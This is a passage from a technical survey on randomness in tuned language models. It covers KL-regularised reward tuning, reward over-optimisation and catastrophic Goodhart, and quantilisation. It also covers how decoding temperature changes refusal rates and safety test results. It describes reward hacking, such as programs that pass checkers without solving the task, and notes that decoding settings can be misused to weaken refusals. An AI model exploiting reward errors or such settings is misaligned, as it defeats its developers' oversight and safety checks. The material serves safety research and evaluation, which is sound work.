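In equilibrium, each player mixes so that the other has no reason to prefer either action. Column's prizes do not depend on k, so Row should play Top half the time whatever the value of k. Column should play Left with probability 1/k, which makes Row indifferent between its actions. Raising Row's top prize should therefore change Column's behaviour but not Row's.

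Foster used k = 2, 4 and 8, three base prizes from $10 to $1,000, and twelve versions of each prompt that varied the letters and the order of the actions. For each combination, Foster collected 40 replies from each open-weight model and 10 from each commercial one, each in a new conversation. With reasoning turned on, this gave 8,640 replies per open-weight model and 2,160 per commercial model. The models ran at T = 1 wherever the provider allowed it.

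With reasoning, all six models responded to their own prize. As Row at k = 8, they played Top in 95 to 99.7 per cent of replies, while the equilibrium share is 50 per cent. In Goeree and Holt's 2001 experiment, 96 per cent of human players also chose Top. As Column, most models played Left less often when k rose from 2 to 4, but their share of Left hardly changed between 4 and 8, even though the equilibrium share falls from 25 to 12.5 per cent.

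Quantal response equilibrium predicts that Row will favour Top as k rises, but not this strongly. If both players have the same λ and value only the money, the softmax version gives Row a probability of at most about 85 per cent at k = 8, whatever λ is. A simpler explanation that fits better is that Row assumes Column is equally likely to play either action. At k = 8, Top is then worth 4.5 units on average and Bottom 1.5, so Row should always play Top. At k = 2, both actions are worth 1.5.

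In that tied case, the models almost always chose whichever action was listed first. Gemma 4 did so in all 1,440 of its replies as Row at k = 2, and the other five did so in at least 96 per cent of theirs. Since Foster listed each action first equally often, Top was played about half the time in the pooled data, as equilibrium requires, even though each prompt almost always produced the same choice when repeated. An analyst who fitted a λ to the pooled choices would mistake the effect of list order for randomness.

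Making the prizes ten times as large changed no model's average share by more than 4.4 percentage points. Under a softmax rule with utility in dollars and a fixed λ, the same increase would multiply the log-odds by ten if beliefs about the opponent stayed the same. The models may respond to the ratios between prizes rather than the amounts, although shares already close to 100 per cent had little room to change.

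In a separate task, Foster removed the opponent and told the models which probabilities to use, such as choosing one letter with probability 3/4 and the other with 1/4. When a model answers immediately at T = 1, sampling produces these frequencies if the letters' logits differ by log 3, about 1.10. None of the models reliably produced the requested frequencies without help, and showing them their earlier choices did not fix this. A tool that returned random numbers brought the frequencies much closer, but most models with access to it remained exploitable in the game. Random sampling therefore does not give a model control over its own choice probabilities, even when the prompt states what they should be.

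### An experiment with a known reward

Buchanan and Foster, Pechon-Elkins and Chun, and Foster all tested models that developers had already tuned after pretraining. Buchanan and Foster call Llama 3.1 8B Instruct the base model only because it preceded their own fine-tuning. The position bias and the failures of IIA could therefore have arisen in pretraining, instruction tuning or reward tuning. The 2022 calibration study *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* compared pretrained models with an RLHF model on single-letter answers, but it measured confidence on questions with correct answers, not the consistency of preferences across menus.

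To find out what reward tuning contributes, researchers could start with an open-weight, instruction-tuned model and keep a copy as the reference. They would train the model to choose among portfolios by answering with one letter, and reward each choice by a formula they set themselves. Some runs would use a KL penalty with a known β, and others would have no penalty. The researchers would then read the logits of the tuned and reference models on new menus, so that neither decoding temperature nor sampling error affects the results. At the KL-regularised optimum, the log-odds between any two options on a menu should equal the reference model's log-odds plus the difference in reward divided by β.

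The tuned model should therefore keep the reference model's position bias. Suppose the reference model favours the first-listed option by 1.38 logits, the average for Qwen 3 14B in Buchanan and Foster's main set of menus, and is otherwise indifferent between two portfolios. If one portfolio earns 0.5 more reward and β = 0.5, the optimally tuned model chooses it 92 per cent of the time when it is listed first and 41 per cent of the time when it is listed second. A plain softmax over rewards would give 73 per cent in both orders.

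The same applies when an option is added. If adding a clearly worse third portfolio changes the reference model's odds between the first two by a factor of five, it should change the tuned model's odds by the same factor. A tuned model that violates IIA by exactly as much as its reference model would support the formula, and one that satisfies IIA where its reference model violates it would count against the formula.

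The same relation covers choices made after reasoning if the reward depends only on the final choice. Researchers would then have to compare choice probabilities averaged over many runs of each model, because the final logits of a single run also depend on the reasoning in that run.

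## How far the KL penalty protects against errors in the reward

Every reward contains mistakes. A reward model learns from a limited number of ratings, and a checker may pass a program that satisfies the tests without doing the job. Tuning on such a reward can favour bad answers that score well. Developers rely partly on the KL penalty to prevent this.

The three views of a tuned model's randomness explain this protection differently. On the Bayesian view, the protection comes from the prior, because an answer that the reference model almost never gives stays rare unless the reward supplies strong evidence for it. On the bounded-rational view, an answer with a mistakenly high reward becomes common once the error in its reward outweighs the penalty for moving away from the reference model. If the randomness is only what training has not yet removed, the main protection is that training stopped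 before the optimiser had fully exploited the errors, and more training would gradually remove that protection.

### A limit on how far an answer's probability can rise

The Bayesian and bounded-rational views share an optimum, so the same limit applies to both. Dividing the formula for π\* by the reference probability gives

π\*(y) / π0(y) = exp(r(y)/β) / Z

The numerator is at most exp(r_max/β). Z is the average of exp(r/β) over the reference model's answers, so it is at least exp(r_min/β). Therefore

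π\*(y) / π0(y) ≤ exp( (r_max − r_min) / β )

Summing over individual answers shows that the same limit applies to any group of answers, such as all those that reveal a password. Suppose the reference model gives a certain kind of bad answer once in a million times, and rewards lie between 0 and 1. At β = 1, tuning can raise that rate to at most 2.7 in a million. At β = 0.1, it can raise the rate by a factor of about 22,000, to 2.2 per cent. Below a β of about 0.072, the limit exceeds 100 per cent and no longer restricts the rate.

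The limit is tight in the worst case. If the bad answer mistakenly gets a reward of 1 and every other answer gets 0, the bad answer's probability at the optimum is 2.2 per cent when β = 0.1 and 99.8 per cent when β = 0.05.

The danger is smaller when ordinary answers already score well. By Jensen's inequality, Z is at least exp(m/β), where m is the reference model's average reward. If m is 0.9, a bad answer with a reward of 1 can become at most 7.4 times as likely at β = 0.05. The penalty therefore protects least on problems that the reference model nearly always fails. Suppose it solves a problem once in 100,000 attempts and passes the checker without solving it once in 10,000. Both kinds of answer get a reward of 1, so tuning keeps the ratio between them at ten to one, and ten out of eleven passing answers are false solutions at any β.

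In RLHF the reward has no fixed range. If a reward model's scores run from −5 to 5, the limit at β = 0.1 is exp(100).

The limit also holds only at the optimum. A cap on the KL divergence gives much weaker protection, because the divergence is an average and one kind of answer can account for all of it. A model within 1 nat of the reference model (the nat is the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms) can give the one-in-a-million answer 9.5 per cent of the time, and a model within 10 nats can give it 76 per cent of the time.

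### Reward errors as an opponent's moves

Ortega and Lee's *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* gives a different reason to want the KL penalty. It shows that maximising the penalised objective is equivalent to playing a game against an imaginary opponent. The agent first chooses the probability of each answer. The opponent then subtracts an amount from each answer's reward, and incurs a penalty that grows exponentially with that amount. If the agent always gave the same answer, the opponent would cut that answer's reward, so the agent spreads its probability over several answers.

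The opponent's costs can stand for errors in the reward. Let Δ(y) be the amount by which the reward overstates the value of answer y. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, work out which errors the penalty covers. With β as the KL coefficient, they are the errors with

Σ π0(y) exp(Δ(y)/β) ≤ 1

For any such error and any model π,

E[r − Δ] ≥ E[r] − β KL(π, π0)

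So the score that training maximises is a lower bound on the true average reward. The proof repeats the step that produced the evidence lower bound, with Δ/β in place of the reward. Jensen's inequality gives E[Δ]/β − KL(π, π0) ≤ log Σ π0(y) exp(Δ(y)/β), and the right-hand side is at most zero. This inequality holds for every model and every error in the set, so the bound applies even though real reward errors exist before training starts, while the imaginary opponent picks its error after the model is chosen.

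The worst error for a given model is Δ(y) = β log(π(y)/π0(y)). Subtracting it from the rewards at the optimum makes all answers equally good. In the three-answer example at β = 1, this changes the rewards of 0, 1 and 2 to 0.77 each, which is the guaranteed average. At β = 0.25 the guaranteed average rises to 1.44, but only because the penalty protects against a smaller range of errors. The worst error then lowers answer C's reward by 0.56, compared with 1.23 at β = 1.

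The condition allows large overstatements only on rare answers. For a one-in-a-million answer, the overstatement must stay below 13.8 at β = 1, 1.4 at β = 0.1 and 0.69 at β = 0.05. The condition therefore suits a reward model that is accurate on ordinary text and unreliable on strange text. It also requires the reward to understate some answers if it overstates others. If the reward only overstates, the guarantee drops by β times the logarithm of the sum. If the only error is one extra point for a one-in-a-million answer, the drop is 0.002 at β = 0.1 and 0.31 at β = 0.05.

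None of this helps explain why an existing model is random. Brekelmans and colleagues note that any random policy has an adversarial interpretation, and that penalties other than KL protect against differently shaped sets of errors. Pitis likewise lists robustness among several justifications for the softmax that do not uniquely support it. The adversarial interpretation is more useful for testing the reward, because it identifies the errors that the penalty cannot protect against.

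### Errors with heavy tails

For some errors, the sum in that condition is infinite at every β. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than exp(−tx) for every t > 0, as x grows. Financial returns are a familiar example. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) splits the reward into the true utility V and an error X, and proves that a KL penalty may give no protection when the error makes the reward heavy-tailed. For any target reward and any divergence above zero, some model has an average reward above the target and a smaller divergence from the reference model.

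The proof raises the probability of scoring above a high threshold t to c/t, for a constant c, which adds at least about c to the average reward. The table uses c = 10 and compares a reference model whose scores are heavy-tailed, with probability 1/t³ of a score above t, to one whose scores are not heavy-tailed, with probability exp(−t).

| Score t | Share of answers above t after tuning | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, light tail |
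|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.02 | 10.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

With the heavy tail, the divergence approaches zero while the gain in reward stays the same. If V is light-tailed, its average under the tuned model must then stay close to its average under the reference model. The tuned model therefore has a very high reward but is no more useful than before. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. The penalised objective also has no optimum, because Z is infinite.

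The theorem shows that such models exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think reward and divergence are more likely to grow together, possibly with some real gain in utility. They are more pessimistic about runs that hold the divergence at a fixed target, because the model can then raise its reward by making its few extreme answers more extreme, and stay at the target by lowering the quality of the rest.

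Light-tailed errors are harmless if they are also independent of V. The factor exp((V + X)/β) then splits into exp(V/β) and exp(X/β), so tuning favours high V exactly as it would without the error. If V has no upper limit, its average grows without limit as β shrinks. Without independence, this can fail even if the error averages zero at every level of V. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the error varies only where V lies between −1 and 1. Nearly all answers with very high rewards then owe their score to the error. Kwa and colleagues give the average V of these answers as 0 in the limit, but the correct value is 1. Either way, selecting harder on the reward stops improving the answers.

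To see which case applies in practice, they examined two open reward models, Starling, which has 7 billion parameters, and a smaller one with 1.4 billion. Rewards for 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model were roughly normally distributed, and therefore light-tailed. Rewards for 30,000 strings of random tokens were light-tailed for the smaller model, but the result for Starling was ambiguous. They also searched for strings that Starling scored highly, and the best had a reward of 2.24, against an average of 0.33, and a log-probability of about −1,340 under the Llama model. Using that string in 1 per cent of answers would add 13 nats to the KL divergence and only about 0.02 to the average reward.

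That is reassuring about these two models, though both are small and the search covered a tiny part of the possible strings. A checker's rewards of 0 and 1 cannot have heavy tails. Developers could also cap a learned reward, but capping causes problems where extreme values are real. For example, a stock-trading agent with capped rewards would have no reason to prefer a large loss to a huge one.

### Over-optimisation as divergence grows

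Reward models without heavy tails still lead to over-optimisation, which Lambert describes as learning so much from a given reward that performance outside the training distribution drops. The classic measurements are in Gao, Schulman and Hilton's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). A "gold" reward model stood in for human raters, and a proxy reward model learned from its judgements. As training raised the proxy score, the gold score first rose and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in gold score from reinforcement learning followed

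R(d) = d (a − b log d)

where a and b are constants fitted to the reward model's size and data. The gain peaks at log d = a/b − 1 and is gone at log d = a/b. By this formula, a run loses its whole gain when its divergence reaches e², or about 7.4, times the divergence at the peak.

At a given divergence, adding a KL penalty raised the proxy score but did not measurably improve the gold score. In that set-up, the penalty had no benefit beyond that of stopping earlier, which is consistent with the view of randomness as a leftover. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the gold score fell because errors and utility were not independent, so answers that exploited the proxy also had features that people dislike.

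Methods without a separate reward model have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that, for DPO and similar methods, the same formula relates divergence to win rates judged by GPT-4. The formula fits with half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for answer length changed the curve but did not prevent over-optimisation, and may have made it worse.

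More recent work asks how much divergence a given amount of data can support. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) finds that performance grows roughly as

√ min( log M, K )

where M is the number of human-style comparisons behind the reward model and K is the KL budget. The experiments used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and the law explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation. Up to constants that the formula omits, a budget beyond log M is wasted. Doubling the useful budget means squaring the number of comparisons, for example from 10,000 to 100 million. A developer with a fixed set of ratings therefore cannot buy much more safe optimisation by collecting a few more.

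*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) argues that keeping a model close to its reference still means maximising the wrong reward, only over a smaller region. It proposes correcting the reward for its likely errors instead. The objection is fair, although a reward model usually makes its fewest mistakes near the reference.

### Sampling from the top of a trusted distribution

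Quantilisation limits the damage from errors in the reward without relying on the reward's size. According to the forum post *when to use quantilization*, a q-quantiliser ranks the actions in a base distribution by expected utility and returns a random one from the top fraction q. Jessica Taylor proposed the method in a paper that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute announced in *New paper* (2015). Her motivating example is a system told to make money on the stock market, with no regard for whether it causes a crash.

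Restricting a distribution over actions to a fraction q of its probability makes each action at most 1/q times as likely as before. If an action's hidden harm is never negative, the average hidden harm is also at most 1/q times its average under the base distribution. With q = 0.01, the chance of a disaster can rise from one in a million to at most one in 10,000.

The divergence of this quantiliser from its base distribution is at most log 100, or 4.6 nats. A model limited only by a KL budget of 4.6 nats could produce the same disaster 38 per cent of the time. Heavy tails in the reward error make no difference to a quantiliser because it uses only the ranking of outputs by reward, so a mistaken reward of a million has the same effect as one slightly above the rest.

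In the three-answer example with q = 0.2, the top fifth is all of answer C and a third of answer B. The quantiliser gives B and C half the time each, for an average reward of 1.5. The KL-regularised optimum that also makes C five times as likely (at β of about 0.68) has an average reward of 1.34, because it still gives answer A 16 per cent of the time. The quantiliser has the highest average reward of all distributions that keep the ratio at or below 1/q.

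The guarantee requires that the utility function omit no benefits and that the base distribution rarely incur any costs it omits. The post defends the second condition with the example of a teacher, who may forget to mention some failures but should not leave out mistakes they often make. If good answers are so rare that q has to be one in a million, the cap gives as little protection as the ratio bound does at a small β.

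### When the reference model only imitates people

The ratio bound and quantilisation both multiply the reference model's probabilities. They protect people only if that model makes bad behaviour rare. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, argue that a model trained to predict human behaviour may not, even if the humans would never behave badly. Their argument has four steps:

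1. In a new situation, a careful Bayesian imitator does not know enough to rule out everything that the humans would never do, so it gives such actions some probability.
2. Reinforcement learning can find those actions and make them common.
3. Policies that earn nearly the highest possible reward tend to have short descriptions.
4. An imitator that follows Occam's razor is especially reluctant to rule out behaviour with a short description.

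A tuned model can have a small KL divergence from the imitator and still have a large one from the humans. Suppose the humans never take some action, but the imitator gives it a probability of 0.001. A tuned model identical to the imitator then has zero divergence from the imitator and infinite divergence from the humans.

The formal result uses an idealised imitator that considers every computable hypothesis about the humans and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. Each hypothesis has a twin that makes the same predictions until some event first happens, and from then on predicts whatever maximises the reward. Data from before the event cannot distinguish the two. If describing the switch takes 20 extra bits, the twin has at least 2⁻²⁰, about a millionth, of the original's weight. A tuned model can then behave like the twin for the rest of its existence with a total KL divergence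 from the imitator of about 14 nats.

More training data barely helps, because it rules out simple events as triggers only once they have occurred, and the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet occurred grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on Mixtral, an open language model. A tuned copy played a teacher in a written conversation, the original played the student, and the reward was how positive the student's replies sounded. With a fixed KL budget of 20 nats per 256-token episode, the teacher learned to say nothing, which led the student to say nothing too, and an empty reply earned a neutral reward of 0.5. Starting the silence used most of the budget, and continuing it used little. With 10 nats, the teacher did this only some of the time. GPT-3.5 preferred the untuned model's transcripts to the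 20-nat teacher's in 89 per cent of comparisons and to the 10-nat teacher's in 85 per cent.

A model that always behaves in some way can stay within 10 nats of the reference model only if the reference model behaves that way at least once in 22,000 times. Cohen and colleagues doubt that so many real teachers answer a student with repeated silence, so Mixtral probably overestimates how often people do this. The effect was no weaker in longer conversations, so the researchers advise developers to watch the total divergence rather than the divergence per token. Silence probably earned the most reward, but that is not why it was simple, so the experiment does not test the third step.

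This result is awkward for the Bayesian view, in which the spread of the reference model's answers is valuable because it reflects real uncertainty. Some of those answers are there only because the model could not rule them out, and tuning can select them.

Cohen and colleagues propose a more pessimistic imitator. It gives each action the lowest probability assigned by any hypothesis that remains plausible, and uses the leftover probability as its chance of asking a human for help. As long as the true description of the humans is among the plausible hypotheses, the imitator never overestimates how likely they are to take any action. A system kept close to the imitator is then guaranteed to be at least as close to the humans. However, the system sometimes stops to ask for help, and it may forgo strategies no human would have tried. Nobody yet has a practical way to build such an imitator for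 language. Several models trained separately might approximate it, but Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend this approach where mistakes could be catastrophic.

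## How decoding temperature changes refusals and safety measurements

A safety test often checks whether a model refuses a harmful request, and the result can change with the decoding temperature even when the weights stay the same. Suppose the first token determines whether the model refuses, and the only two options are a token that begins a refusal and one that begins an answer. Decoding at temperature T divides the logits by T, which raises the odds of a refusal to the power 1/T.

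| Refusal probability at T = 1 | At T = 0.5 | At T = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.9999 | 0.91 |
| 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.45 |

Lowering the temperature raises the probability of whichever option is already more likely, whether or not it is safe. On the third prompt, this makes the model comply more often, and at T = 0 it would comply every time.

Real models choose among thousands of tokens, which makes refusals more fragile at high temperatures than the table suggests. Suppose the refusal opening has a probability of 0.99 and a hundred other tokens share the remaining 0.01 equally. At T = 2 the refusal opening falls to 0.50, rather than the 0.91 it would have with a single alternative, because the higher temperature raises the probability of all hundred alternatives. Many sampling programs limit this effect by truncation, discarding all but the most likely tokens. If the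 program keeps only the top 20, the refusal opening falls only to 0.84.

A low temperature can make a model refuse more often. If one refusal opening has a probability of 0.40 and ten ways of starting an answer have 0.06 each, the model refuses 40 per cent of the time at T = 1 and 82 per cent at T = 0.5. When a model refuses in one standard phrase but complies in many different ways, lowering the temperature can therefore make refusal the more likely outcome, even if compliance was more likely at T = 1.

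### Refusals across seeds and temperatures

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) measured how often refusals change between runs. Larsen gave 876 harmful requests from two public test sets to four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every request 20 times, with five random seeds (the starting values of the random number generator) at each of four temperatures. Another language model labelled each of the 70,080 answers as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance.

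Across all 20 answers, the label changed at least once for 18 to 28 per cent of requests, depending on the model. The next table gives the percentage of requests whose label changed among the five answers at a single temperature.

| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T = 0 | 4.9 | 5.1 | 9.2 | 12.0 |
| T = 0.3 | 9.9 | 12.7 | 15.4 | 17.6 |
| T = 0.7 | 11.3 | 17.2 | 20.1 | 18.6 |
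| T = 1 | 12.6 | 23.6 | 22.8 | 18.4 |

These percentages depend on the number of answers sampled as well as on the model. If a model refuses a request 99 per cent of the time, the chance that the label changes is 5 per cent across five answers and 18 per cent across twenty. Figures from studies with different sample counts are therefore not directly comparable.

The label changes at T = 0 come partly from rounding on the server and partly from the judge, which ran at its default temperature of 1. For 154 requests, Qwen 2.5's five answers at T = 0 were identical, character for character, yet the judge gave mixed labels to nine of these. Larsen treats nine as a lower bound on how many of the model's 81 label changes at that temperature came from the judge. If the judge was equally inconsistent on the other requests, it would account for about 51 of the 81.

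Much of the instability also involves partial answers. On average across the models, the label changed for 24.9 per cent of requests under the three-way scheme, but for 11.4 per cent when Larsen counted partial compliance as refusal.

Compliance was lowest at T = 1, at 3.0 per cent of answers, so it did not rise steadily with temperature. Larsen suggests that text sampled at higher temperatures may be less coherent and so address the request less. The two-option arithmetic gives another possible explanation, since a higher temperature makes refusals more common on requests that a model usually answers. In an average compliance rate, increases on some requests can therefore offset decreases on others.

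Requests for copyrighted text had the least stable labels. For 89 per cent of them, fewer than 16 of the 20 answers had the same label, compared with 22 per cent of requests about hacking and none of the 15 about self-harm. This is consistent with the models' refusal probabilities being closer to one half where the boundary of harm is unclear. Larsen also finds that, within each model, requests with more compliant answers have less stable labels. Part of this correlation follows from the definition of stability as the share of answers with the most common label. A request with 16 refusals and four compliant answers therefore scores 0.8 whatever the reason for the split.

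For Llama 3.1 8B, a single answer matched the majority label of the five seeds for 98.7 per cent of requests at T = 0 and 90.3 per cent at T = 1. Larsen recommends taking at least three samples per request, with more at high temperatures, and using low temperatures for safety-critical applications. Low temperatures make behaviour more repeatable, including compliance with any request the model usually answers. The majority label is also a weak standard for safety because it hides occasional compliance. A model that complies once in 20 attempts still has the majority label "refuse".

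### Keeping refusals stable at high temperatures

Developers raise the temperature when they want more varied text, for example in fiction. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) tested how this affects refusals in seven open-weight models with up to 27 billion parameters. They used 2,650 prompts, about half of them harmful and half harmless, and drew ten answers to each at T = 1, 1.5 and 2. Three judge models voted on whether each answer was a refusal. The vote matched the majority of three human raters on 45 of the 50 answers checked.

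For each model, the team took the prompts it refused under greedy decoding and counted how often its sampled answers were also refusals. At T = 2, an average of 91.9 per cent were, ranging from 84.0 to 97.9 per cent across models and test sets. The remaining answers were not all compliant, since some were incoherent.

The loss looks larger when we count prompts instead of answers. The table shows the percentage of these refused prompts that got at least one coherent non-refusal in ten samples. The last column is for the method Howard and colleagues propose.

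| Model | Sampling at T = 1 | Sampling at T = 2 | Gated decoding at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17.2 | 25.1 | 11.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 10.9 | 20.6 | 5.2 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 14.2 | 28.4 | 6.3 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 10.5 | 20.3 | 4.7 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 16.9 | 38.2 | 5.9 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 6.8 | 14.5 | 1.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.2 | 15.6 | 2.0 |

Losing a refusal is not a safety failure when the prompt is harmless. In one test set of 200 prompts, half of them harmless, Qwen3.5-9B refused 128 under greedy decoding, so it refused at least 28 harmless ones.

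Truncation matters as much as temperature. With Llama's default truncation, the team's detector classed 70.5 per cent of its answers at T = 1.5 and nearly all at T = 2 as degenerate text, so the team gave this model a stricter truncation rule. The other six models kept their default settings. Each row of the table therefore reflects both temperature and truncation, and differences between rows can't be attributed to the models alone.

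Gated decoding first generates an answer greedily and compares it, token by token, with a list of known refusal openings. If the text stops matching the list, the program discards it and samples a new answer from the original prompt at the high temperature. If the text still matches when it ends, the program returns the greedy refusal. A few tokens are usually enough to identify a refusal because models refuse in such similar words. In one test set, 87 of Qwen2.5-7B's 91 greedy refusals of harmful prompts began with "I'm sorry, but I".

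With the gate, the average share of preserved refusals rose from 91.9 to 98.3 per cent at T = 2, and the typical response time for other prompts grew by 2 to 4 per cent. Two classifiers that screen prompts for harm preserved a similar share of refusals, but they also applied greedy decoding to many prompts that the models would have answered, up to 77 per cent of them in one test set. The gate's main weakness is that it misses refusals with unusual openings. It missed 20 per cent of Qwen2.5-7B's greedy refusals, though most of the sampled responses to those prompts were still refusals.

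In the two-option case, the gate makes the model refuse every time when a prompt's refusal probability is 0.60. A prompt with a refusal probability of 0.40 passes through the gate, and the model refuses it 45 per cent of the time at T = 2. Howard and colleagues acknowledge that the method preserves mistaken refusals and adds no protection where the greedy answer is already harmful. They also note that people can misuse decoding settings to weaken an open model's safety training.

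Neither Larsen nor Howard and colleagues varied the KL coefficient β or the length of training, so their results don't show how either affects the stability of refusals. The formula for the KL-regularised optimum predicts that lowering β and lowering T can change the refusal rate for a borderline request in opposite directions. Suppose the reference model refuses a request 20 per cent of the time and refusing earns 0.1 more reward than complying. At β = 0.25 and T = 1, the optimally tuned model refuses 27 per cent of the time. Halving T lowers this to 12 per cent, because compliance is still more likely than refusal. Halving β instead raises it to 36 per cent, because the reward favours refusal. To measure the effects of β and training length, researchers could tune copies of one model with different values of each, then sample each copy many times at T = 1.

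### How many samples a safety test needs

If a model gives a harmful answer to a prompt with probability p, the chance of seeing at least one in n independent samples is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a model gives unsafe answers at a rate of 0.1 per cent, a tester who draws 1,000 samples has a 63 per cent chance of seeing at least one. Raising that chance to 95 per cent takes about 3,000 samples. If 1,000 samples contain no unsafe answers, the true rate could still be almost 0.3 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. A single greedy run shows only one answer, and repeating it adds almost no information.

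The test also has to use the temperature at which people will use the model. In the two-option case, a harmful answer that appears once in 1,000 samples on average at T = 1 appears about once in 19,000 at T = 0.7, so a test at the lower temperature would need about 19 times as many samples to find it. Outside testers of commercial models can't always match the settings, because companies may fix them or not disclose them.

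*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) compared one greedy answer with 10,000 samples at T = 1 for each of 313 plainly worded harmful requests. The table shows the percentage of requests that produced at least one harmful answer.

| Model | One greedy answer | 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6 | 99.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6 | 74.0 |
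| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6 | 63.9 |
| Phi-4 | 1.0 | 27.1 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3 | 17.9 |

The number of samples can also change which model looks safer. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B at small sample counts, but to more beyond 1,000 samples.

With so many samples, even rare mistakes by the judge can distort the results. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer to 63 per cent of requests from a perfectly safe model. The judge can't have been that unreliable on Olmo's answers, since it flagged answers to only 17.9 per cent of the requests. Even if all of those were false alarms, its error rate would be about two in 100,000. Unless it made many more mistakes on the other models' answers, most of the harmful answers it found for Llama and Qwen were real.

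Drawing 10,000 answers to every request is expensive, so Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They sample from an altered copy of the model that gives harmful answers more often, and then correct for the alteration. If p(y) is the original model's probability of answer y, q(y) is the altered copy's, and h(y) is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise, then

harm rate = average of h(y) p(y) / q(y) over samples from q

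Suppose the altered copy gives a certain harmful answer half the time and the original gives it once in 10,000 times. Each appearance counts as 0.0002, the ratio of the original's probability to the copy's. In 500 samples from the copy, the answer appears about 250 times, so the average is about 0.0001, which matches the original's rate. Sampling from the original would produce the answer only once in 10,000 samples on average.

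The estimates matched those from direct sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The method requires the probabilities of whole answers under both models, which testers who can see only a commercial model's text don't have. It also measures one wording of a request at a time, and Angell and colleagues found that harmless rewording can change the rate by several orders of magnitude.

### Forecasting behaviour that tests have not yet shown

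A deployed model answers far more prompts than any test contains. If prompt i produces a certain behaviour with probability pᵢ, the chance that the behaviour appears at least once when each of n prompts gets one answer is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

If each of a million prompts has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a given behaviour, there is a 63 per cent chance that the behaviour appears at least once. The risk can also be concentrated in a few prompts. If one prompt in 10,000 usually produces the behaviour and the rest never do, a test of 1,000 prompts has a 90 per cent chance of containing no such prompt.

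In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate how dangerous the worst prompt in a large deployment will be from a much smaller test. They measure each test prompt's probability p of producing the behaviour and look at the highest values. According to extreme value theory, the highest values in a large sample follow one of three patterns under fairly general conditions. Jones and colleagues rescale the probabilities and assume that the highest values follow the Gumbel pattern, one of the three. Every tenfold increase in the number of prompts then multiplies −log p for the worst prompt by the same factor.

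Suppose the worst of 100 prompts typically has a probability of one in a million, and the worst of 1,000 has one in 10,000. Then −log₁₀ p falls from 6 to 4, two thirds of its earlier value. Applying the same ratio to each further tenfold increase in prompts gives a forecast of 2.67 for 10,000 prompts and 1.78 for 100,000, or probabilities of about one in 460 and one in 60. In practice, Jones and colleagues fit the pattern to the ten highest values in the test.

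They tried this on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, with two Claude models from 2024 and the corresponding base models. From tests of 100 to 1,000 prompts, they forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. About 72 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, and 34 per cent were too low. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the test prompts, gave forecasts that were too low 72 per cent of the time. Underestimates are the more dangerous mistake because they give developers false confidence. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts missed by far more than a factor of ten.

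In most of these experiments, Jones and colleagues computed the probability the model assigns to one fixed harmful text, or to a key word in it. This takes much less compute than sampling but only approximates the chance of a useful harmful answer. They also assume that the test prompts come from the same distribution as deployment prompts. Since every p in the calculation belongs to one decoding setting, a forecast made at one temperature doesn't apply to another.

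### Systematic and random errors

Counting failures doesn't show whether a model fails in the same way each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separate the two cases by splitting a model's error into

error = bias² + variance

The bias is the error of the model's average behaviour, and the variance measures how far individual runs scatter around that average. The main quantity, error-incoherence, is the variance divided by the total error. It is 0 for a model that always gives the same wrong answer and close to 1 when almost all the error comes from differences between runs.

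The study tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and safety questionnaires, usually with at least 30 samples per question. For the science and general-knowledge questions, the worked examples in the prompt also changed between samples, so part of the variance in those results comes from the prompts rather than from random decoding.

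Error-incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning or the number of actions. When the team split the answers to each question at the median length, the longer half also had higher error-incoherence, although accuracy was about the same in both halves. Larger Qwen3 models' errors were less random on easy questions, but on the hardest ones the random share of the error stayed level or rose, though the trend was noisy. Averaging several answers reduced the variance in proportion to their number and left the bias unchanged. Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

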